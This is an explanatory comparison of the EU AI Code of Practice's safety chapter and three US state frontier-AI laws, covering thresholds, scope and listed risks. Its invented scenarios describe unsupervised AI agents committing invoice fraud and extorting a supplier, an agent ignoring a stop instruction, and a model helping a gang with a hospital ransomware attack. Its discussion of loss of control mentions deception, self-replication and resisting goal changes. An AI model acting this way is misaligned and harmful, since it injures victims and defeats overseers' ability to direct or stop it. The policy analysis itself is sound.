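# Which Risks Frontier AI Developers Must Cover: The EU Code of Practice and US State Laws Compared

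## What must frontier developers write down under the EU Code and the US state laws?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, must now write down how they deal with the severe harms those models could cause. In the European Union, this duty is based on the AI Act, a regulation that applies in every member state, and on a code of practice that describes one way to comply with it. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed their own.

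A company that offers one model in both the EU and the US faces two different lists of risks. Both include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but only the EU list names harmful manipulation, and only the US list names serious crimes, such as murder or extortion, that a model commits without human oversight. The company could write one document or two, and could cover every risk on either list or only what each text requires. How much choice it has depends partly on the legal status of each text, which varies more than the similar wording suggests.

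The EU Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with severe risks. Here, "the EU Code" means that chapter, and "the state laws" means the three US statutes.

### Frameworks and capability thresholds

The main document under both the EU Code and the state laws is a framework in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks. The EU Code calls it a Safety and Security Framework, and the state laws call it a frontier AI framework. SB 53 defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). According to the law's preamble, the major developers had already begun to publish such frameworks voluntarily, but the uneven quality of their reporting was a reason to make it mandatory.

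Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a dangerous virus might set the threshold at the point where the model lets a person with a basic biology education complete steps that normally take a specialist. Before each release, staff test whether the model reaches the threshold, for instance by comparing how far novices get with and without its help. If it doesn't, the developer releases it with the usual safeguards. If it does, the framework might require filters on the relevant answers and tighter protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The developer then delays the release until those measures are ready.

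Neither regime specifies where such a line should lie. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, one of ten topics its framework must cover. Other topics include the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models the company uses only internally. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics in slightly different wording. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" them.

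The EU Code sets more detailed rules for the thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the developer's models have reached. The developer must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have already reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss a model's abilities and users can find ways around safeguards. Developers that sign the Code commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

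The state laws contain no equivalent rule about when to stop. They require a developer to explain how it uses risk assessments in deciding whether to release a model, and to do what it has said it will do. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

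### Which developers the rules cover

Both regimes identify the models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, if training used more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, may exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it, according to a side-by-side summary of the four texts by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

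The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and count any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards the total. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that figure. Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must write a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information with each new model and report serious safety incidents.

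The EU has no revenue test, although the Code lets small and mid-sized signatories give less detail in their reports on individual models. A hypothetical company whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under the European rules but none of the American ones. A hypothetical start-up with hardly any income and a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations would fall under both, but only the European rules would call for the full risk assessment process. A company could hardly have to produce a framework for California and nothing for the EU unless it kept its models out of Europe. In practice, the developers with two lists to reconcile are those that count as large frontier developers under the state laws and also sell in the EU.

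Geography narrows this group very little. RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that SB 53 has no such clause. But developers release their models nationwide, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as a de facto national standard.

### A voluntary code with a binding law behind it

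The state laws are statutes that bind every company within their scope. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but the Code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

Signing the Code gives a company a route to compliance that the authorities have already accepted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. However, the Code's opening states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (full text online in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

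A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", a phrase METR quotes from Article 55, and the Commission assesses them. Without a template pre-approved by the regulator, the company must build its own case that it evaluates its models, reduces their risks, secures them and tracks incidents. It also has somewhat more freedom. According to METR's summary, the Act itself requires risk assessment and mitigation, while the written framework, the reports that accompany each model and the rules on internal governance come from the Code. The European list of named risks also comes from the Code, so a non-signatory could in principle organise its risks under other headings, though it would have to persuade the Commission that nothing important was missing.

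Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025, and the Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms for which the safety chapter has little relevance, since the Commission expects it to concern only the few providers of the most advanced models. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to the safety chapter but not the other two, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. For severe risks, this is equivalent to signing the whole Code.

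Meta refused the whole code, arguing that it restricts innovation. TechInformed observed that the first list included no Chinese developers, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek appears on the Commission's list. Like Meta, they would need to prove compliance another way for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

### When the duties begin

The four texts take effect in stages, and for developers the date of the framework duty matters most.

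| Instrument | Framework duty starts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and EU Code | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Registration of large developers open |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Signed; other duties start on 1 January 2027 |

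In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

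The AI Office quickly used the first of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

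New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In mid-November 2026, the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November, and that large developers must register by the day the law takes effect.

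Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state, and whistleblower protections apply. A year later, they must also publish a framework and undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. On METR's reading, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but need not judge whether its models are safe. The later date for the framework will make little difference to most large developers, since California already requires them to publish one and New York soon will.

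Federal litigation or new definitions in California could still change this timetable or the scope of the laws. A White House executive order of late 2025 set up a task force to litigate against state AI laws that the administration considers excessive, though the Future of Privacy Forum judged the order's practical effect unclear at the time. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The 10^26 threshold may therefore not last, particularly as training runs grow.

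### Where the framework goes

The state laws require a large developer to publish its framework on its website, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets or security. It must also publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. Failure to follow the framework is a violation, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Under the EU Code, the main reader is the regulator. A signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

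### The companies under both regimes

METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers subject to both the AI Act and the three state laws. All four have signed the EU Code, so each has accepted its list of risks in addition to the American one.

It is harder to tell from outside whether the state laws cover some other large companies. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code and easily pass the revenue test, so the state laws cover them if they have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The same is true of Meta, which has to comply with the AI Act without relying on the Code. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* should soon make it easier to tell which companies are covered. The version that the state Senate passed bars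 large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless they have filed a disclosure statement, and it requires the state's emergency management agency to publish the names of those that have filed.

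## Which risks does each list name, and where do they overlap?

The EU Code lists four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must identify and assess. The state laws instead have a single definition of "catastrophic risk", which combines a minimum amount of harm with a few kinds of model behaviour that could cause it (harm routes). Harm caused in any other way is not a catastrophic risk, however large it is.

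The table compares Appendix 1.4 of the EU Code with section 22757.11(c) of SB 53. The Code text comes from the full version Zacherl put online, and the SB 53 text from AGORA's copy of the statute.

| Risk domain | EU Code, Appendix 1.4 | SB 53, section 22757.11(c) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons or materials much easier to develop or acquire | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
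| Cyberattack | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | A cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not listed |
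| Autonomous crime | Not listed | Conduct by the model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident |
| Risks beyond the list | The signatory must look for them | No duty to look |

SB 53 puts unsupervised cyberattacks and unsupervised crimes into one route, so it formally has three routes rather than four. "Autonomous crime" is shorthand for the unsupervised crimes and does not appear in any of the laws.

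New York and Illinois use the same definition as California. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 as enacted repeat California's routes, minimum harm and exclusions word for word, apart from the numbering and how they write figures. The definitions match because of late changes. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the state bills originally set the minimum harm at 100 deaths. The final version of California's SB 53 lowered it to 50, and the other bills followed. SB 53 was also the first of these bills to include loss of control, which New York added only in its last round of amendments.

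The two states' definitions list only four crimes, including extortion and theft, but summaries can make that list look broader or narrower than it is. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* correctly calls the definitions identical, but says they cover any conduct that would "constitute a crime" if a human did it. Fine's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* refers to "physical crimes", although extortion and theft need not be physical.

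California's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition of catastrophic risk but applies it to any foundation model, a broader category that includes models below the 10^26 threshold. California therefore protects an employee who handles safety incidents at a frontier developer and reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models. The Illinois whistleblower rules use the ordinary definition, which covers only frontier models, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules.

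### The shared domains have different boundaries

Both lists include CBRN, but the EU entry covers more situations. Suppose a model helps a vaccine laboratory alter a virus, and the virus escapes. A signatory to the EU Code has to consider this scenario because the Code refers to accidents as well as attacks, and to materials as well as weapons. The state entry requires a weapon, which a vaccine strain is not, so it does not apply even if the outbreak kills thousands of people.

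The EU entry also covers more steps towards an attack. It lists design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use, while the state laws mention only creation and release. If a model helped someone get an order for a dangerous toxin past a supplier's checks, the EU entry would clearly apply. Under the state laws, a developer could argue that buying a toxin is not creating a weapon.

The texts also measure the model's help in different ways. The EU Code's test is based on the effect of the help, namely whether it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they could do. The state laws' test is based on the quality of the help, which must be "expert-level", a standard Gluck describes as relatively high. The two tests will often give the same answer, but not always. A model might give a novice advice that is no better than a good student's, but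 be available day and night for months and correct each mistake. This could lower the barriers a great deal without any of the advice reaching expert level.

The gap is much larger for cyberattacks. The EU entry mainly covers help for human attackers. Its examples are automating vulnerability discovery, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), using models during an operation, and scaling up attacks. The state route covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a model finds a flaw and writes the exploit for a criminal who then runs the attack, the route doesn't cover it, however much damage results. The route is narrower than SB 53's own preamble suggests, since the preamble cites AI-enabled hacking as a concern and refers to both malicious uses and malfunctions.

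The EU entry doesn't require a human attacker, so it can probably cover an attack that a model launches by itself. However, it covers only "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, a limit the state route doesn't have. If an unsupervised agent tried factory-default passwords on industrial equipment and wrecked machinery worth $1.5 billion, the attack would be large but hardly sophisticated, so it would fit the state definition better than the EU entry. A signatory would still be unwise to ignore such an attack for that reason. The state laws don't define "cyberattack", so their scope is also open to some dispute.

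The EU Code defines loss of control by whether people can still shut a model down, while the state laws define it by whether the model has evaded control. If a bank gradually handed so many of its operations to a model that nobody could safely switch it off, that would arguably meet the EU test, but it would not meet the state test because the model would not have evaded anyone's control. The EU entry also lists ways the problem might arise, such as deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI systems without human involvement. A signatory can use this list as a starting point for its tests. The state laws' definitions contain no such list.

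The state wording may be broader in one respect, because it applies if a model evades its developer *or* its user. An agent that ignores a customer's instruction to stop has evaded its user, even if the developer could still cut off its access. It is less clear that the EU Code covers this case, since it refers to people losing the ability to shut the model down, and the developer still has that ability. But evasion alone is not enough under the state laws, which require the same minimum harm for every type of risk they list.

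### How the state laws limit catastrophic risk

The minimum harm refers to harm that could happen, so a developer cannot wait for a disaster before it acts. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will "materially contribute" to deaths, injuries or losses on the required scale, even if the model isn't the main cause. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in it. Gluck notes that the final text replaced both conditions with the broader standard.

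Whether an incident meets the financial floor depends on what counts as property. All three laws include intangible property, so stolen funds should count, and probably destroyed data. All three exclude a fall in the value of shares. If an attack destroyed $400 million worth of equipment and data at a listed company, and its market value then dropped by $3 billion, only the $400 million would count and the incident would fall below the floor. The laws do not settle whether revenue lost while a company's systems are down is a "loss of property". Lost revenue can make up a large share of the cost of a cyberattack, so this could determine whether some incidents meet the floor.

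All the harm must also arise from a single incident, a term that none of the laws defines. A sudden event, such as the release of a nerve agent, is clearly one incident, but it is harder to say whether harm that builds up across many small events qualifies. If an AI agent commits hundreds of small thefts, a developer will want to count each one separately, while an attorney general will want to treat them as one incident.

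The laws then exclude three kinds of risk. One is risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore need not count a model's ability to recite a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk. However, the exclusion does not apply just because a rival's foundation model gives the same answer. A harder case is a model that gathers facts from fifty obscure papers and arranges them into a working plan, because the plan may not be publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" even though each fact is.

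The second exclusion covers lawful federal government activity. The third applies when a model is combined with other software and does not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if software controlling a chemical plant fails and causes an explosion, the developer of a model that only wrote the plant's daily summaries is not responsible for a catastrophic risk.

### How the EU Code looks for further risks

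The EU Code sets no numerical threshold. It also has no separate significance test for the four specified systemic risks, because the drafters already considered the severity and sources of these risks when choosing them. Signatories must identify all four. If they are unsure what a listed risk covers, the Code's recitals advise them to decide in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A chatbot that exaggerates the merits of a vacuum cleaner is therefore not a case of harmful manipulation, even if it misleads a few customers.

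Measure 2.1 also requires the signatory to look beyond these four risks and list others that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The signatory must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, threats to economic security, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider outside research, incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office.

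Next, the signatory analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list. Appendix 1.3 lists many possible sources. Some are abilities, such as long-term planning or computer use. Others are tendencies, including "lawlessness", which is the closest the Code comes to mentioning autonomous crime. The rest are circumstances, such as how many people use the model and how closely anyone supervises it. These are factors to consider in the analysis, and a model with one of them does not automatically pose a systemic risk.

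To count as systemic, a further risk must have three characteristics, which the Code takes from Article 3(65) of the AI Act:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.
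- Its impact can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the many products that other companies build on the model.

Appendix 1.2 lists six other features that make a risk more likely to qualify, such as how quickly it could materialise, how hard the damage would be to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm.

The first characteristic probably excludes many risks. Bias in hiring advice is a serious problem, and non-discrimination is among the Code's examples, but much weaker models show such bias too, so a signatory could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to the frontier. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces alongside the Code, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to confirm a narrow reading of this kind, in which the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.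 The test is somewhat similar to the state exclusion for public information, since both remove dangers that exist without the newest models. However, the EU test compares a model with less capable ones, while the state exclusion compares it with sources that are not foundation models.

If a signatory identifies a fifth risk, it must put that risk through most of the same process as the other four. It develops scenarios, runs evaluations, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory has slightly more freedom in the last step, because only the four specified risks must have systemic risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

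This is a lot of work, which gives the signatory a reason to keep the list short, and the signatory makes the initial decision about whether a risk qualifies. The main check is the AI Office, which receives a report on the risk assessment before the model goes on the market and can question what the signatory left out.

California has no equivalent process for finding new risks. The Department of Technology's annual recommendations to the legislature cover the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to pass a new law to add harmful manipulation or cyberattacks directed by humans to that definition.

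### Four invented events

Differences in wording matter only if they change what a developer has to consider, which is easiest to check by applying both lists to the same events. The four events below are invented. Both regimes deal with future risks, so each event stands for a scenario the model's developer could have foreseen. This table breaks the state definition into its elements.

| Event | Conduct on the state list? | No meaningful human oversight? | Harm above the floor? | Catastrophic risk? |
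|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert election persuasion campaign | No | No | No | No |
| $1.2 billion invoice fraud by an unsupervised agent | Yes, theft by false pretense | Yes | Yes, if it is one incident | Probably |
| Hospital ransomware attack by a human gang | Yes, cyberattack and extortion | No | Yes, 60 deaths | No |
| $5 million extortion by an unsupervised agent | Yes, extortion | Yes | No | No |

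**The election campaign.** A political consultancy uses a model to run 40,000 fake social media accounts. Through these accounts, it spends two months befriending undecided voters in a national election who don't know they are talking to a machine, finding out what worries each of them, and tailoring its arguments to those worries.

The campaign closely matches the EU entry on harmful manipulation because it uses deception and personalised targeting to try to change the beliefs and behaviour of a large population. It involves conversations with several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, both of which the Code particularly emphasises. The Code also mentions the danger to democratic processes.

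The campaign meets none of the state laws' elements. Misleading voters is not one of the four crimes, the consultancy supervises the model throughout, and nobody loses their life or property. Even if the campaign were much larger and changed the result of the election, the developer would not have to address it in a framework written only for the state laws.

In a hypothetical invoice fraud, a wholesaler gives an agent access to its email and bank accounts and tells it to improve the company's cash flow. Nobody checks the agent's work. It invents unpaid invoices and sends them to 6,000 businesses, most of them in Europe. The businesses pay an average of $200,000 each, so the agent collects $1.2 billion before anyone notices.

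Obtaining money with a false invoice is theft by false pretense, and no human was supervising, so the conduct fits the state route. The losses exceed $1 billion, and none of the exclusions applies. The developer's best argument is that the frauds were 6,000 separate incidents of $200,000 each. This seems weak, because one agent pursued one plan with one method. It would be stronger if 6,000 customers had each run their own copy of the agent and the copies had committed the frauds independently.

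None of the four EU entries is a clear match. The agent did not break into any computer system, so this is not cyber offence. It deceived people, but accounts clerks at 6,000 companies are not obviously a "large population" or "high-stakes decision-makers". Loss of control is the most plausible candidate, because the wholesaler did not want the agent to commit fraud and the Code lists misalignment with human intent as one of the causes. But the wholesaler could have corrected the agent or switched it off at any time if it had checked what the agent was doing. It is therefore debatable whether the wholesaler had lost the ability to "reliably direct" the agent or had merely failed to use that ability.

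The signatory might still identify the fraud as a risk through Measure 2.1. The Code gives economic security as an example, and a fraud on this scale could have a significant impact on the EU market. The signatory would also have to find that the risk is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely. Both are plausible for a popular agent that can run a long and complicated fraud by itself. However, the outcome depends on the signatory's own analysis, while the state laws list the conduct explicitly.

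**The hospital attack.** A criminal gang asks a model to search for flaws in software that many hospitals use. The model finds one and writes code to exploit it. The gang then encrypts the records of 45 hospitals and demands payment. Its members choose the targets, approve each step and handle the negotiations. Ambulances have to divert, operations are delayed, and 60 patients die.

The state definition does not cover this attack, even though the harm, with 60 deaths, is well above the state floor and both a cyberattack and extortion took place. The gang was in charge, so the model did not act without meaningful human oversight. The third route doesn't apply either. The gang may have broken the developer's terms of use or tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, but the model did what its user wanted, so it would be a stretch to say it evaded control.

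The attack is a clear example of cyber offence under the EU Code. Hospitals are critical infrastructure, the attack affects dozens of them at once, and the model provided skills that the gang may have lacked. A signatory could not question whether this attack was large-scale or sophisticated, as it might have if the gang had used an old, widely available program against a single clinic.

This is probably the most familiar of the four events, since criminals have attacked hospitals this way for years without AI. A developer that read only the state laws could leave it out of its framework. But if the gang had instead told an agent to extort as many hospitals as possible and left it unsupervised for a week, the state route might well apply.

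**The small extortion.** An agent that manages contracts for a manufacturer discovers that a supplier has hidden a safety defect. Without telling anyone, it threatens to publish the evidence unless the supplier cuts its prices by $5 million, and the supplier agrees.

The agent's behaviour is exactly what the second state route describes, but nobody is hurt and the loss is 0.5% of the $1 billion financial floor. Reaching that floor would take more than 200 extortions of this size, and they would have to count as a single incident. The event could still be useful evidence, because a developer that learns its agent will extort a supplier has a reason to ask whether it could do something similar with far more at stake, and that larger risk might be catastrophic.

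The EU list is unlikely to cover the event either. The agent threatened a supplier rather than distorting the beliefs of a population, and it did not attack a computer system. Loss of control might apply if the manufacturer had tried and failed to stop the agent. A single payment of $5 million does not have a significant impact on the EU market, so the event would not by itself qualify as a further systemic risk. As under the state laws, the event is mainly useful as a warning. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider serious incidents and near misses when they compile their list of risks.

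### Does either list contain the other?

Neither list contains the other. The EU list covers the election campaign and the hospital attack, which the state list does not. The invoice fraud is on the state list but at most arguably on the EU one. The lists differ partly because each names a risk that the other omits, and partly because their shared headings cover different things. Besides harmful manipulation, the EU Code adds human-directed cyberattacks, which are at least as important.

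The overlap grows somewhat if the comparison includes the EU's search for further risks. A crime that an AI commits without supervision, and that could cost $1 billion or injure more than 50 people, will often meet the EU's three tests, provided that it could happen in Europe and depends on advanced capabilities. A conscientious signatory might then cover nearly everything on the state list, but one signatory might identify autonomous crime as a systemic risk while another assessing a similar agent did not. The state laws have no comparable way to add the EU's additional risks.

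CSIS reaches a simpler conclusion, that the EU Code covers more risks than any of the state laws. Its report compares six state bills (including the three that are now law), the EU Code, the safety commitments that leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. These nine texts largely agree on how developers should manage risks, and nearly all include frameworks, assessments, safeguards and publication. They differ mainly on which models, companies and risks to cover. According to the report, all the American bills cover CBRN, serious crimes with limited human control, and cyberattacks, and most also cover loss of control. The EU Code adds societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

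The EU Code is broader overall than the state laws. It covers cyberattacks directed by people, accidents with dangerous materials, and manipulation, and it requires signatories to look for other risks as well. It also covers smaller disasters. If a model helped a terrorist release a chemical that injured 30 people and killed none, the event would fall below the state laws' minimum threshold for harm but would still come under the EU Code's entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

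The image of layers is less accurate, because it suggests that the EU Code includes everything in the American bills and adds to it. Serious crime is part of the American core in the report's own account, but it is not among the EU's four specified systemic risks. Both lists have four entries if unsupervised cyberattacks and unsupervised crimes count separately. Fundamental rights, which the report presents as an EU addition, appear in the Code as one of five broad types of risk and as something manipulation could undermine, but not as a separate specified risk. Much of the EU's greater breadth therefore depends on how thoroughly signatories carry out their own search for risks.

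The report's comparison of the states' floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage with the EU's list of "serious incidents" also needs some care, because the two rules have different purposes. The state floor helps determine which risks a framework must address in advance. The EU list, which includes a single death, serious harm to property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights, determines which events a signatory must report afterwards.

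The closer equivalent in the state laws is the "critical safety incident". Fine also uses it for a similar comparison, but with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems rather than those for general-purpose models. Some critical safety incidents have a much lower threshold than a catastrophic risk. For example, a developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if this injures even one person. The gap between the EU and state laws is therefore smaller than a comparison between one death and fifty suggests. The EU's reporting duty is still broader, as Fine also concludes, because it covers harm to rights and the environment and applies however the harm comes about.

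## Why is harmful manipulation named only in the EU Code?

The drafters of the EU Code worked from the AI Act, which already counted threats to democracy among the systemic risks of AI. California's legislators had no such statute to work from, and they defined catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. The committee that analysed SB 53 described AI manipulation as a serious danger but never explained why the bill left it out, so any account of the omission is partly inference.

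### What the EU definition covers

The final text, which Zacherl reproduces, refers to risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The Code defines neither "strategic" nor "distortion". In ordinary usage, "strategic" implies that someone is pursuing a goal, so a chatbot that spreads a factual error by mistake would not qualify. "Distortion" implies that the influence bypasses people's judgement instead of informing it. Because the entry mentions beliefs as well as behaviour, a campaign can qualify even if it changes only what people believe.

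The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so one victim can be enough if that person has enough power. The Code sets no minimum size for a large population and does not list the offices that count as high-stakes. A country's voters clearly qualify, as does a central bank governor about to set interest rates. It is less clear whether a town of 9,000 people or a hospital's head of procurement would.

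The entry lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as means, and any one of them is enough. The glossary describes deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, but leaves the other two terms undefined. Because persuasion is listed separately from deception, a campaign built entirely from true statements chosen to mislead could qualify.

The Code's entry on harmful manipulation can cover influence that people recognize. It applies "particularly" to conversations with several turns and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. Under that wording, signatories look at these cases first, but campaigns that people can detect aren't exempt. A chatbot that openly admits to working for a political party could still fall within the definition.

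Ordinary persuasion falls outside the Code's definition of harmful manipulation. A candidate who uses a model to improve a speech is trying to change the beliefs of a large population, but is not distorting them. Most scams with a single victim also fall outside the definition. If a fraudster clones a grandson's voice and talks a pensioner out of her savings, the victim is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker, although the same trick played on a finance minister might count. A fraud aimed at two million pensioners is harder to classify. An earlier draft named large-scale fraud and the final text does not, but the Code's examples are not exhaustive, so a signatory would be taking a risk if it assumed such fraud was exempt.

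### How the entry changed between drafts

The Code went through three public drafts before the final version. The table compares the entry on manipulation in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final text.

| Version | Name of the risk | Core of the definition | Examples |
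|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation, disinformation or misinformation that threatens democratic values and human rights | Election interference, loss of trust in the media, homogenised or oversimplified knowledge |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values and is specific to high-impact capabilities | Large-scale election interference, coordinated and sophisticated campaigns |
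| Third draft, March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Targeted distortion of behaviour that leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale | Manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, large-scale fraud, exploitation based on protected characteristics |
| Final text, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Exploitation based on protected characteristics |

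The second draft removed harms that can occur without a manipulator. One was misinformation, which includes honest mistakes. Another was knowledge becoming more uniform, which could happen simply because millions of people ask the same few chatbots their questions. The drafters also tied the entry to advanced abilities such as autonomy and persuasion, which made it harder to apply to propaganda that any older model could write.

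The third draft narrowed the entry further. The new definition covered behaviour but not beliefs, and it required both a changed decision and significant harm. The draft also dropped election interference from the examples and moved "democratic processes" to a separate list of risks for signatories to consider. A campaign that left voters badly misinformed without changing how they voted would probably not have met this definition.

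The final text partly reversed this narrowing. It restored the reference to beliefs and an explicit reference to democratic processes. It also removed the tests for a changed decision and for large-scale harm, along with the mention of fraud. The final entry is therefore narrower than the first draft but in most respects broader than the third.

The drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. Their notes do not attribute any edit of the manipulation entry to a particular group, so it is difficult to say who asked for each change. The published comments do show what position each commenter took. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, responded to the first draft a week before the second appeared. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context for a developer to evaluate them in the model itself.

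After the third draft, most of the public criticism came instead from groups that wanted the Code to require more. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, objected that the mandatory list left out discrimination and privacy. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained that assessing threats to democratic processes had become optional. On 2 April 2025, Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process, citing deepfakes and mass disinformation, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. The return of democratic processes in July looks like a response to this criticism, though the drafters did not say so.

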